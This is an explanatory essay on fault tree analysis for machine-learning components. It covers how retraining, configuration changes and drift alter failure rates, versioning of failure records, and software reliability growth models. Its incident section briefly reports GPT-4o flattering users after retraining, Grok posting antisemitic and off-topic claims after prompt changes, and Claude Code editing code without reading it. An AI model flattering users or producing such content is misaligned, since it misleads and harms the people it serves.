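# Changing failure rates of machine learning components in fault trees: updates, retraining and drift

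## Fault trees, constant failure rates and learned components

Fault tree analysis is a method for working out how an accident could happen and how likely it is. The analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as a collision, and reasons backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Engineers at Bell Labs devised the method in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the method's first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration are among the bodies that now require fault trees (Nicoletti and colleagues, 2023, *PFL*).

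To calculate a system's failure probability from a fault tree, the analyst has to assign a failure probability to every part at the bottom of the tree. Each of these is usually a single fixed number. This is reasonable for a valve but much less so for a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that finds obstacles in camera images. Developers retrain and replace learned components while the system is in service, and the conditions around them change too. Either can alter how often the component fails.

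### Events, gates and cut sets

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the accident at the top of the diagram the top event, and the failures at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, basic events. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. Every event either happens or does not, so the basic method cannot represent a half-working brake. The tree includes only the failures that the analyst judges realistic for its top event.

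Take a constructed example, with invented numbers. A vehicle has to stop for obstacles, and each obstacle is one demand, an occasion on which the components must act correctly. A collision happens on this condition:

collision = (detector misses the obstacle OR camera hardware fails) AND backup brake fails

The learned detector misses 2 obstacles in 10,000. The camera fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the backup brake on 1 in 100. For an OR gate with independent inputs X and Y, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X)P(Y), so the probability that the detector or camera fails is 0.0002 + 0.0001 − 0.00000002, or almost 3 in 10,000. The last term subtracts the demands on which both fail, because the sum counts them twice. NASA treats the plain sum as accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1, and the sum can only overestimate the probability. For an AND gate with independent inputs, the probabilities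 multiply, so the probability of the top event is 0.0003 × 0.01, or 3 collisions per million demands.

Analysts usually reach the same figure through minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event. There are two here: a detector miss with a brake failure, and a camera failure with a brake failure. Multiplying within each set and adding the results gives 2 per million plus 1 per million. The cut sets also show that no single failure causes a collision and that two thirds of the total comes from the set with the detector miss, so any error in the detector's number carries over almost directly to the total.

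The multiplication assumes that failures are independent, which is a real weakness. For an AND gate, the general rule is P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X). Suppose heavy rain both hides obstacles and soaks the brakes, so that the backup brake fails on 1 in 10 of the demands on which the detector misses. The detector's cut set then rises from 2 to 20 per million and the total from 3 to 21, although the basic probabilities are unchanged. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, list independence among the assumptions that do not always hold. The problem is worse where two components share a model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which AI agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence.

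### Constant rates for hardware

Many hardware parts fail while running, so the data on them come as failures per hour, written λ. Suppose a working part has the same small chance of failing in every short interval, whatever its age. Divide a mission of length T into n slices. The part survives each slice with probability 1 − λT/n and survives the whole mission with probability (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get thinner. The probability of failure during the mission is therefore

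P = 1 − exp(−λT)

When λT is below about 0.1, the failure probability is close to λT. In illustrative Space Shuttle data published by NASA, a burst disk (a seal meant to rupture under excess pressure) leaks at a rate of 2.55 per 100,000 hours, so the probability of a leak over 217.5 hours is about 0.0055.

That derivation depends mostly on the assumption "whatever its age". Real parts tend to fail often when new, because some left the factory with defects, and often again when old, because they wear. Between these periods, the failure rate stays fairly flat for a long time. NASA's two conditions for a constant rate are that burn-in (running new parts until the weak ones break) has removed all the early failures and that ageing has not begun. An operator who screens new parts and replaces old ones on schedule keeps most of the fleet in the flat middle period. Failures then come mainly from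 unrelated shocks and hidden flaws, and a part's age does little to predict whether it will fail in the next hour. A constant rate is therefore a fair approximation for many parts in mid-life, and it is very convenient because one number covers years of service.

Where a constant failure rate is a poor approximation, engineers with enough data on times to failure can fit a Weibull distribution, which lets the rate rise or fall with age. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (Cauchi, Hoque and colleagues, 2018) lets each basic event pass through several levels of degradation. In its model of a heating and ventilation system, cleaning moves a part back one level and replacement makes it new again. In both cases the failure rate follows a physical process that engineers broadly understand, in which parts get worse with time and maintenance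 undoes some of the damage.

Some failures are better measured per demand than per hour of operation. A relief valve, for example, either lifts when the pressure reaches its limit or it doesn't, so the analyst enters a probability of failure per demand directly. Some parts need both an hourly rate and a per-demand probability. For a detector, the per-demand form is the obvious choice. If each demand has a failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure over n independent demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 3 collisions per million demands, a fleet that meets 100,000 obstacles has about a 26% chance of at least one collision. This calculation also assumes that p stays constant from the first obstacle to the last.

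### What a failure rate means for a learned component

Software does not wear out. A program that handles an input correctly today will handle the same input correctly in ten years if neither the program nor anything it runs on changes. Its faults are present from release until someone removes them.

Civil aviation largely excludes software from failure probability calculations. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that assessors usually set numerical failure targets only for hardware. For software, they require a development process whose rigor depends on how severe a failure would be. The guidelines deliberately avoid the idea of a software failure probability. Pai departs from this practice by entering a neural network in a fault tree as a basic event. The network checks images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft for No Entry signs, so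 that the system can warn a distracted crew.

Pai's justification is that a trained network whose weights no longer change is a fixed function. Call it f, and let g(x) be the correct response to input x. The same image always produces the same response, right or wrong, so there is no randomness inside the component. The randomness lies in which images the aircraft happens to meet. If input x turns up with probability Pr(x), the probability of failure is

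p = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · Pr(x)

where the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one. (For a generative model that can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, the term becomes a probability between 0 and 1.) Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, arrive at the same quantity from software engineering. They present it as an extension of the older probability of failure on demand. The distribution Pr(x) is what that field calls the operational profile, the mix of situations that a component meets in use.

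Nobody can sum over every possible image. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how reliably the classifier gives the correct answer in each, and weight the results by the operational profile. The cells can equally well be situations that an engineer would recognise, such as fog or night. The formula then becomes

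p = Σₛ wₛ · pₛ

where wₛ is the share of situation s in the profile and pₛ is the probability that this version of the component fails in it. A version here means one complete configuration: weights, prompt, settings, data sources, tools and serving software. The failure rate belongs to a version and a profile together, and quoting it for the component alone leaves out half of the definition. The error on a test set is a reasonable first estimate of p, but only so far as the mix of cases in the test set resembles the mix in use.

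Not every error counts as a failure in the fault tree. In Dong and colleagues' example of a traffic-light classifier, labelling a red light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red mostly causes delay, but overall accuracy treats the two errors the same. The tree in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) also includes answers that arrive after their deadline, which accuracy scores don't measure. Its calculation also needs an estimate of how often the correct answer is positive, which depends on what the vehicle encounters as well as on the classifier.

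This approach works best for a component with a narrow task. The sum requires a list of situations and a definition of a wrong answer, and analysts can provide both for a sign detector. Jackson and colleagues argue that classical risk assessment fits large language models poorly because analysts cannot specify in advance how the models will fail. That objection applies to the whole fault tree, so a better estimate of p does not answer it.

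### Steps and drift

Three terms in the formula for p can change. When a developer replaces f with a new version, the rate jumps up or down at the moment of the update. When conditions in the world change Pr(x), or people change what counts as the correct answer g(x), the rate changes even though the component stays the same. This is called drift. A change in g is easier to overlook than a change in Pr(x). If an airport authority gives an existing sign a new meaning, the cameras record the same images and the network gives the same responses as before, but some of those responses are now wrong.

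Some invented figures for a sign detector show how the two interact. All are misses per 1,000 signs.

| Version | In clear weather | In fog | Overall, 10% fog | Overall, 20% fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 1 | 20 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrained | 3 | 10 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

A foggy season raises the old version's miss rate from 2.9 to 4.8 without any change to the software. Retraining halves the misses in fog but triples them in clear weather, so the new version is worse at the first airport and better at the second. The two versions have the same miss rate when fog makes up one sixth of the profile, so which one is safer depends on where the aircraft will taxi.

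A gate can turn a small change in a component's failure probability into a much larger change in the system's. Pai specifies a system that confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 successive images, so the system fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more. With a miss probability of 0.1 per image, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000, well within the target of 2 in 10,000. At 0.2 per image it gives about 4 in 1,000, so doubling the miss probability multiplies the failure probability by nearly 80. The exact factor may be inaccurate, because the formula treats the images as independent and, as Pai acknowledges, successive video frames are not. Pai uses the formula only to set requirements, and wants verification to use realistic, correlated images.

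Pai treats the miss probability as constant while the distribution of inputs is stable, and asks engineers to state the probability for a period that matches the stable one. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in service, since a changed prompt, tool or workflow may invalidate the earlier evidence. Between updates and with stable inputs, a constant per-demand rate is therefore as defensible for a detector as a constant hourly rate is for a valve in mid-life. Analysts already re-run fault trees as failure records come in, a practice that NASA describes as common in the nuclear industry. Each new record for a valve in mid-life sharpens the estimate of the same λ, but last year's record for a learned component may describe a different failure rate, because the component or its inputs may have changed since.

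### Three versions of the constructed detector

In the constructed collision example, the detector's miss rate of 2 in 10,000 applies to one version, A. Suppose the operator runs three versions in turn over a million demands, while the camera and the backup brake stay the same.

| Basic event | Probability per demand | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector misses, version A | 2 in 10,000 | 500,000 demands |
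| Detector misses, version B | 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 demands |
| Detector misses, version C | 8 in 10,000 | 200,000 demands |
| Camera hardware fails | 1 in 10,000 | all 1,000,000 demands |
| Backup brake fails | 1 in 100 | all 1,000,000 demands |

The top-event probability of 3 per million demands is correct for the 500,000 demands that version A handled. For the other 500,000, the fault tree must use a different failure probability for the detector.

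## Deciding when a change creates a new version

The constructed detector came already divided into versions A, B and C, but in a real system the analyst has to find the boundaries between versions. Model names are a poor guide, because a developer can retrain a model and keep its name, or change the software around a model without changing the model. A failure rate is a count of failures divided by a count of demands, so if a boundary is in the wrong place, the analyst divides one version's failures by another version's demands.

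### The parts of a version

For a service built on a language model, a version includes the system prompt, which gives the model the developer's standing instructions, and the settings that control how the model picks each next word. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) also counts filters, caching and routing as parts of the configuration being assessed. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping evidence about AI systems current, adds permissions, memory and workflow. A detector's version also includes its thresholds, and any model's version includes its hardware and numerical format.

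| Part | Changes that can move the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | Retraining, fine-tuning, compression to fewer bits per weight |
| Prompt | One added or deleted instruction |
| Settings | Sampling temperature, time allowed for reasoning, detection threshold |
| Data sources | A new document collection, a different search index |
| Tools and permissions | A renamed field in a tool's output, wider access |
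| Surrounding software | Filters, caching, handling of earlier conversation |
| Serving software and hardware | A new compiler, a different type of chip, a routing change |

The table omits training data because it acts only through the weights. Adding images to a database does not affect the component until someone retrains it on them. The record of a version should still name its training set, since an analyst looking for the cause of a regression (a failure in a case the old version handled correctly) will want to check it.

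Changing a threshold can affect the failure rate as much as changing the network's weights. Suppose an engineer raises the requirement in Pai's airport system from 6 of 12 images to 8 of 12 to reduce false alarms, without changing the network. At a miss probability of 0.1 per image, the system fails about 4 times in 1,000, more than 80 times as often as before.

Data sources are hard to version because many change constantly. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure and presents it as current, so that a technician takes the wrong action although no single component appears to have failed. Any new document could cause this, but opening a new failure record for every document is impractical. A reasonable compromise is to count the choice of sources and the indexing method as parts of the version, and to treat the routine arrival of documents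 as drift. An agent's memory, which grows with each task, can be handled in the same way. Pan and colleagues are stricter about systems that modify themselves, and would treat every modification such a system keeps as a versioned repair, with independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after.

### How an update moves failures between cases

An update usually fixes some cases and breaks others. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the reverse is a positive flip. If N is the share of demands with negative flips and P the share with positive flips, then

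p(new) − p(old) = N − P

The average error shows only this difference. Take 100,000 obstacles in the constructed collision example, again with invented numbers:

| | New version detects | New version misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version detects | 99,974 | 6 |
| Old version misses | 12 | 8 |

Misses fall from 20 to 14 per 100,000 obstacles, but the collisions they cause could still more than triple. Suppose that all 20 of the old version's misses happen on dry roads, where the backup brake fails on 1 demand in 100, and that the new version misses 8 obstacles on dry roads and 6 on wet roads, where the brake fails on 1 demand in 10. The old version's misses then lead to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 collisions per 100,000 obstacles, and the new version's lead to 8 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.1 = 0.68.

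*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured flips in neural networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The figures below are percentages of the test images. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Update | Old error | New error | Negative flips | Positive flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same network (ResNet-18), trained again | 30.24 | 30.29 | 6.44 | 6.39 |
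| Larger network of the same family (ResNet-50) | 30.24 | 25.85 | 4.89 | 9.28 |
| Larger network of another family (DenseNet-161) | 30.24 | 22.86 | 4.03 | 11.41 |
| Twice the training images per category | 28.58 | 23.65 | 3.98 | 8.91 |

In the first row, training the same network on the same data a second time left the error almost unchanged, but the new copy failed on about one in eleven of the images that the old copy had classified correctly. Each training run reaches one of many solutions with similar average error, and these solutions make mistakes on different images. Fine-tuning both versions from the same pretrained weights did not prevent this. On a second set of photographs, of plants and animals, 7.77% of the images still changed from correct to wrong.

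The errors overlap considerably. If the mistakes of the old ResNet-18 and the new ResNet-50 were independent, about 18% of images would be negative flips, but the measured share was roughly a quarter of that. Yan and colleagues reduced it further by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the images that the old one got right. For the retrained ResNet-18, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35%, though overall error was slightly higher. They also found that the model's measured uncertainty was relatively high on flipped images, but not high enough to separate them clearly from the rest in advance.

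These are old classifiers with error rates far above what a safety engineer would accept, so the percentages do not carry over to a detector that misses 2 obstacles in 10,000. The mechanism probably still applies, because ordinary training does not require a new model to preserve its predecessor's correct answers. Regressions can also be invisible on ordinary inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness, where an update makes a model vulnerable to deliberate manipulation that its predecessor withstood.

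A generative model can pass a prompt on one run and fail it on the next, so comparing versions also requires running the old version twice on the same prompts to see how many negative flips to expect by chance. A version with a 10% chance of failing on a given prompt will pass the first run and fail the second 9% of the time, even without an update. An analyst who runs the old and new versions only once each will count such cases as negative flips.

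### Incidents in deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI released it under the same name on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The training had combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reported that its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the release evaluations measured flattery specifically.

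Two problems with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 came from changes to its prompt. On 14 May, someone made what xAI called an unauthorized modification, and Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. In July, an update to code upstream of the bot restored retired instructions for about 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic material. xAI said the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. The public could see the effects of both changes within hours.

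Anthropic's three faults of August and September 2025 were in serving software. The first sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September and grew worse from 29 August, according to Anthropic's status notices, *Model output quality* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests at about 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one request misrouted. The second fault, a misconfiguration of servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted some output from three models between 25 August and 2 September. The third, a latent compiler bug, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which describes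 both of these faults.

Internal checks missed these faults at first, and Anthropic found them only after numerous user complaints, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes, which kept them from showing up in the evaluations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in question.

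Averaging makes a fault like the first one hard to see. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of requests fail on a correct server and 20% on a wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate is 2.1%, which would look like noise. With 16% misrouted, it is 4.9%. Recording which server handled each request would show the tenfold difference in either case, given enough failures to count.

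The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 involved three different parts of the configuration. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces them to a lower default for reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers), a caching bug and a new line in the system prompt. The bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Software meant to clear the model's old reasoning once went on clearing it at every turn, so that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen to do so. The new prompt line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. For one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the dates give this sequence:

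| Period in 2026 | Days | Default effort | Caching bug | Word limits in prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 26 March | 22 | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March to 7 April | 12 | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7 to 10 April | 3 | High | Yes | No |
| 10 to 16 April | 6 | High | No | No |
| 16 to 20 April | 4 | High | No | Yes |

A failure record under the name "Opus 4.6" would pool all five periods. Sorting the failures by date alone would not separate the periods properly, because users could choose their own effort level and the bug affected only resumed sessions. The log therefore has to include the version with each request.

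Anthropic did not report what share of requests any of the three changes affected. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression from the prompt line. When engineers later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The caching bug passed code review and several layers of automated tests. InfoQ (2026) notes that many Anthropic staff were also using different builds from the public. Customers again noticed the problems first. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that an AMD executive had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code more often without reading it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her audit, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match.

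### When to start a new failure record

Splitting a component's history into too many versions leaves little data for each one. If a component completes n independent demands without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so a million failure-free demands give a limit of about 3 per million. If those demands were spread evenly over a year of weekly releases, each of the 52 versions would have only about 19,000 demands, and its limit would be about 156 per million. Some products change faster than weekly. Claude Code's release number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days after 10 April 2026.

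Treating several versions as one hides regressions. Versions A, B and C of the constructed detector should produce about 100, 30 and 160 misses over their combined million demands. The pooled rate is 2.9 misses in 10,000 demands, but C, the version now in service, misses 8 in 10,000. The fault tree gives 3.9 collisions per million demands with the pooled rate and 9 with C's own rate.

The second mistake is harder to repair. An analyst can merge two records at any time but cannot take a pooled one apart unless somebody logged the version with each demand. That suggests logging finely and pooling later, where there is a reason to:

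1. Log the complete configuration with every demand, or with every batch that ran on the same one.
2. Open a new failure record when a part changes that could alter the component's output on some demand in its operational profile.
3. Keep using the old record only with a written argument that the change cannot move the failure rate by an amount that matters to the fault tree.
4. If the developer restores an earlier configuration in full, resume its record.

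Drift does not create a new version under this rule. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* distinguishes drift from configuration changes because each can invalidate a different part of an assessment. The analyst should note the date of any known drift in the existing record.

One argument for the third step needs no labelled data. If both versions are deterministic, the analyst can run them on the same recorded demands and count the share d on which their outputs differ. Only those demands can change the failure rate, so it cannot change by more than d. For example, a detector might miss 2 obstacles in 10,000, and the analyst might accept a shift of a tenth of that, or 2 in 100,000. By the 3/n formula, about 150,000 recorded demands with no differences would be enough, provided they represent the operational profile. A compressed model that changes one output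 in 1,000 exceeds the limit by a factor of 50, even though its accuracy score might hardly change. It therefore needs its own record, although its failure rate may be no worse.

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) takes a similar position on test evidence in general. Evidence carries over by default only if digital fingerprints of everything it depends on are identical. A team may adopt a looser standard, such as ignoring formatting changes in a configuration file, but must write it into its policy, where others can review it. *R-BED* instead bases the response on the size of the change and how critical the changed part is to the evidence. Its register lists the parts each item of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. Staff may only have to note the change, a person may have to confirm that the evidence still holds, or engineers may have to retest. This saves work,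 but it relies on someone judging correctly how much a small change matters. That judgment can be wrong even when engineers are confident, as Anthropic's were about a prompt line of two short sentences.

Sometimes a system's design makes a new record unnecessary. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an AI system that chooses among a fixed set of permitted statistical analyses. A rule limits the rate of false positives whichever analysis the system chooses, so changing the model, prompt or sampling temperature requires no new evidence about that rate. The limit does not cover real effects that the system misses. In a fault tree, the basic event "reports a false effect" could therefore keep its bound after a model swap, but "misses a real effect" would need a new record.

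### Configuration records

All of this requires the operator to know which version of the system was running. Pan and colleagues want each failure linked to the system version, the exposure and any corrective action. They note that existing registries of AI incidents mostly do not record exposure, so failure rates cannot be calculated from them. For agents, their proposed log also covers retrieved information, tools used, changes to memory and human interventions. With such a log, an analyst could compare failures before and after a repair, which a list of incidents does not allow.

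*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) proposes a format for the configuration itself, borrowing from software configuration management, the long-established practice of identifying each part of a product and controlling changes to it. Every prompt, model, tool and skill is a separate item, and any edit creates a new revision instead of overwriting the old one. A baseline fixes one set of revisions that belong together, which is close to what a version means for a fault tree. The format also records links between items, so when one item changes, an impact level spreads along the links to whatever depends on it. This process always stops because levels can only rise and there are finitely many of them, and it has a single least solution for a given starting point.

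In Quessada-Vial's comparison of five commercial and open-source platforms for running language-model applications, all five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to fix a baseline for the whole configuration. Tests of the proposal with three agent frameworks showed that their different descriptions of a system could be translated into equivalent records. The tests did not measure whether such records lead to better failure-rate estimates. The proposal also keeps the configuration the developer intended separate from what happened in a particular run, so a misrouted request, like those of August 2025, would show up only in the record of the run.

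### Unannounced changes to hosted models

A company that rents a model over the internet cannot fingerprint the model's weights or inspect the servers. The best-known early evidence of unannounced change is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that much of the drop came from formatting, because the June version wrapped its code in extra markup, which the test counted as failure. A test of recognising prime numbers had a similar flaw. It contained only primes, so its results could not show whether the model had lost the ability or only changed its default guess.

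The objection is sound about the model's ability, but a fault tree represents whether the component performs its function in the system. Extra markup is a failure on every demand where it appears if a program passes the model's answer straight to a compiler, but it may not be a failure if a person copies out the code.

Auditors can test for a change without deciding which answers are correct. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collected repeated answers to the same prompts from a hosted model and from a reference copy, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's openly released Llama models gave answers with a different distribution from those of the original weights. A customer of a closed model has no reference copy but can store answers from when it assessed the model and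 compare later answers with them. A difference shows that something changed, but doesn't establish that the failure rate rose.

Test prompts must take the same route as the real work. The Claude Code changes of 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so a customer who sent test prompts there in March would have found nothing wrong while the coding tool was getting worse. Provider notices help only a little with dating a change. In the first entry of *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, OpenAI said it was investigating a potential issue but gave no cause or start time.

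If the provider doesn't announce changes, the analyst can fall back on review dates, as in *R-BED*, which require a new check after a set period even if no change has been noticed. The interval between checks also limits how much exposure can't be assigned to a version with certainty. If Monday's test answers match the stored ones and Tuesday's do not, the demands in between may belong to either version. The analyst can calculate each version's failure rate with and without those demands, and should test more often if the difference is large enough to affect the top event.

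## Software reliability growth models and what they assume

Keeping a separate failure record for each version leaves little data in each record. Software engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, because each bug fix during testing produces a slightly different program. They pooled the failures from all versions and fitted a curve, assuming that the program fails less often as developers remove its faults. The curve and its assumptions make up a software reliability growth model. The model estimates the current failure rate and forecasts later ones, and it needs far fewer failures from each version than a separate record would.

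The models rely on a distinction between failures and faults. In *Software Reliability Theory*, a failure occurs when the user sees that the program no longer delivers the service they expect. A fault is the defect in the code that causes the failure. One fault can cause many failures before someone removes it.

### The main models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. Their program starts with N faults, and each fault causes failures at the same rate φ. Whenever the program fails, the developers remove the responsible fault at once and add no new one. After i fixes, the failure rate is

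λ = φ(N − i)

With 100 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, the program at first fails about once an hour. The rate drops to 0.99 per hour after one fix and to 0.1 per hour after 90. The remaining assumptions are that failures are independent and equally severe, and that the program runs the same way in testing as in production. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025) lists them in its review of growth models for use on outages of machine learning services.

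The analyst estimates both N and φ from the gaps between failures. If the gaps lengthen quickly, the best-fitting N is close to the number of faults already found. If they do not lengthen, the best-fitting N is infinite, because the data contain no sign that fixing faults helps.

Goel and Okumoto (1979) replaced the steps with a smooth curve. Let m(t) be the expected number of failures by time t, and a the number expected in unlimited testing. If failures arrive in proportion to the faults that remain, then dm/dt = b(a − m), and the solution is

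m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt))

λ(t) = ab·exp(−bt)

The second line, the intensity, is the expected number of failures per hour at time t. The number of failures in any period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the area under the intensity curve for that period. This is a non-homogeneous Poisson process, a model of random events whose expected rate changes over time.

With a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, the intensity starts at 1 failure per hour. After 230 hours, exp(−2.3) is about 0.1, so the intensity is down to 0.1 per hour and the testers have seen about 90 of the 100 expected failures. The expected number of failures in the next 10 hours is 0.95, so the chance of seeing none is 39%.

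In the model of Musa and Okumoto (1984), the intensity falls more slowly. Each failure and its fix lower the intensity by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount, since testers tend to find the frequent faults first and later fixes achieve less. This gives

m(t) = (1/θ)·ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the starting intensity and θ sets how much each fix helps. The expected number of failures never reaches a ceiling. In the comparison below θ is 0.039, which makes both intensities start at 1 failure per hour and reach 0.1 at 230 hours.

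| Hours of testing | Goel-Okumoto: failures per hour | Total so far | Musa-Okumoto: failures per hour | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 230 | 0.10 | 90 | 0.10 | 59 |
| 460 | 0.010 | 99 | 0.053 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | 100 | 0.025 | 94 |

By 1,000 hours the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 500. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the data in long-range forecasts.

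Littlewood and Verrall (1973) dropped the assumption that every fix works. In their model, the failure rate after each fix is a random draw from a gamma distribution whose average falls as fixes accumulate. The program improves on average, but any single fix can make it worse. In the simplest case, the gamma distribution is exponential, and if its average falls by 9% at each fix, about 48% of fixes raise the failure rate.

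Hardware engineers had a growth model before any of these. J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed in the 1960s that the failure rates of equipment under development fell along a straight line when he plotted them against operating time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this into a Poisson process with the intensity

λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1)

The rate falls if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, it halves each time the accumulated operating time quadruples.

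Two more curves appear in the work on self-driving cars below. The Weibull growth model has m(t) = θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)], which is the Goel-Okumoto curve when θ₃ = 1. The Gompertz model has m(t) = θ₁θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₁θ₃, with θ₂ and θ₃ between 0 and 1. This curve can be S-shaped, so the failure rate may rise before it falls.

### Rare faults and faulty fixes

Even for ordinary software, the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure is badly wrong. Edward Adams studied field records of large IBM products in 1984 and found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running time. A small minority of the faults caused most of the failures users were likely to meet.

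The curve changes shape if some faults cause failures more often than others. Take 100 faults and an initial rate of 1 failure per hour, as before, but suppose that 10 of the faults cause 0.091 failures per hour each and the other 90 cause 0.001 each. After 460 hours, the testers will almost certainly have found the 10 frequent faults but only about 37% of the rare ones. The failure rate is then 0.057 per hour, compared with 0.010 for equal faults, and 57 faults remain instead of one. Musa and Okumoto's slower curve is meant to capture this pattern.

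Fixes also fail more often than the early models assume. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin and colleagues (2011) examined fixes to Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system, and found that at least 15% to 24% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect. Combined with Adams's result, this means that fixing a rare fault can raise the expected failure rate. Removing a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average lowers the failure rate by 0.0002 per year. If the fix has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a failure every five years, it adds 0.002 per year on average, ten times the reduction.

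Growth models can still be useful for conventional software. A large program receives hundreds of small fixes, so its failure rate can fall overall even if a few of them make it worse. The models have also been successful in practice. *Interval Approach to Testing Software* (1994) reports an experimental comparison in which two Poisson models based on running time, one of them Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, did better than the others on simplicity, capability and accuracy of prediction.

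### Growth assumptions under retraining

For a learned component, the analyst has to ask whether the same assumptions survive retraining.

Testing has to resemble use, because the failure rate depends on the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this dependence as a central insight of software reliability engineering. Developers of learned components often seek out difficult cases, which raises the failure rate in testing above the rate in use. If a company moves its test cars from city streets to highways, the failure rate curve may fall even though the software has not changed. The weighted sum over situations partly corrects for this if the log records the situation of each demand.

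The next assumption, that fixes are local and mostly correct, is harder to defend. A conventional fix changes a few lines of code, and an input that never reaches those lines gets the same response as before. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so any input may get a new response. The negative flips in Yan and colleagues' image classifiers occurred even when retraining involved no new data and no intended fix. Growth models also rely on counting faults, and a neural network has no obvious faults to count. An engineer who adds foggy images to a training set cannot identify a particular defect that retraining removed. N and a can still be parameters of a curve, but they no longer represent anything that developers remove.

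Littlewood and Verrall's model comes closest to describing retraining, since it allows any change to reduce reliability. It still assumes that reliability improves on average with every change, and the analyst needs data from many changes to estimate that average. A program in testing may receive hundreds of fixes, whereas a detector in service might get three new versions in a year.

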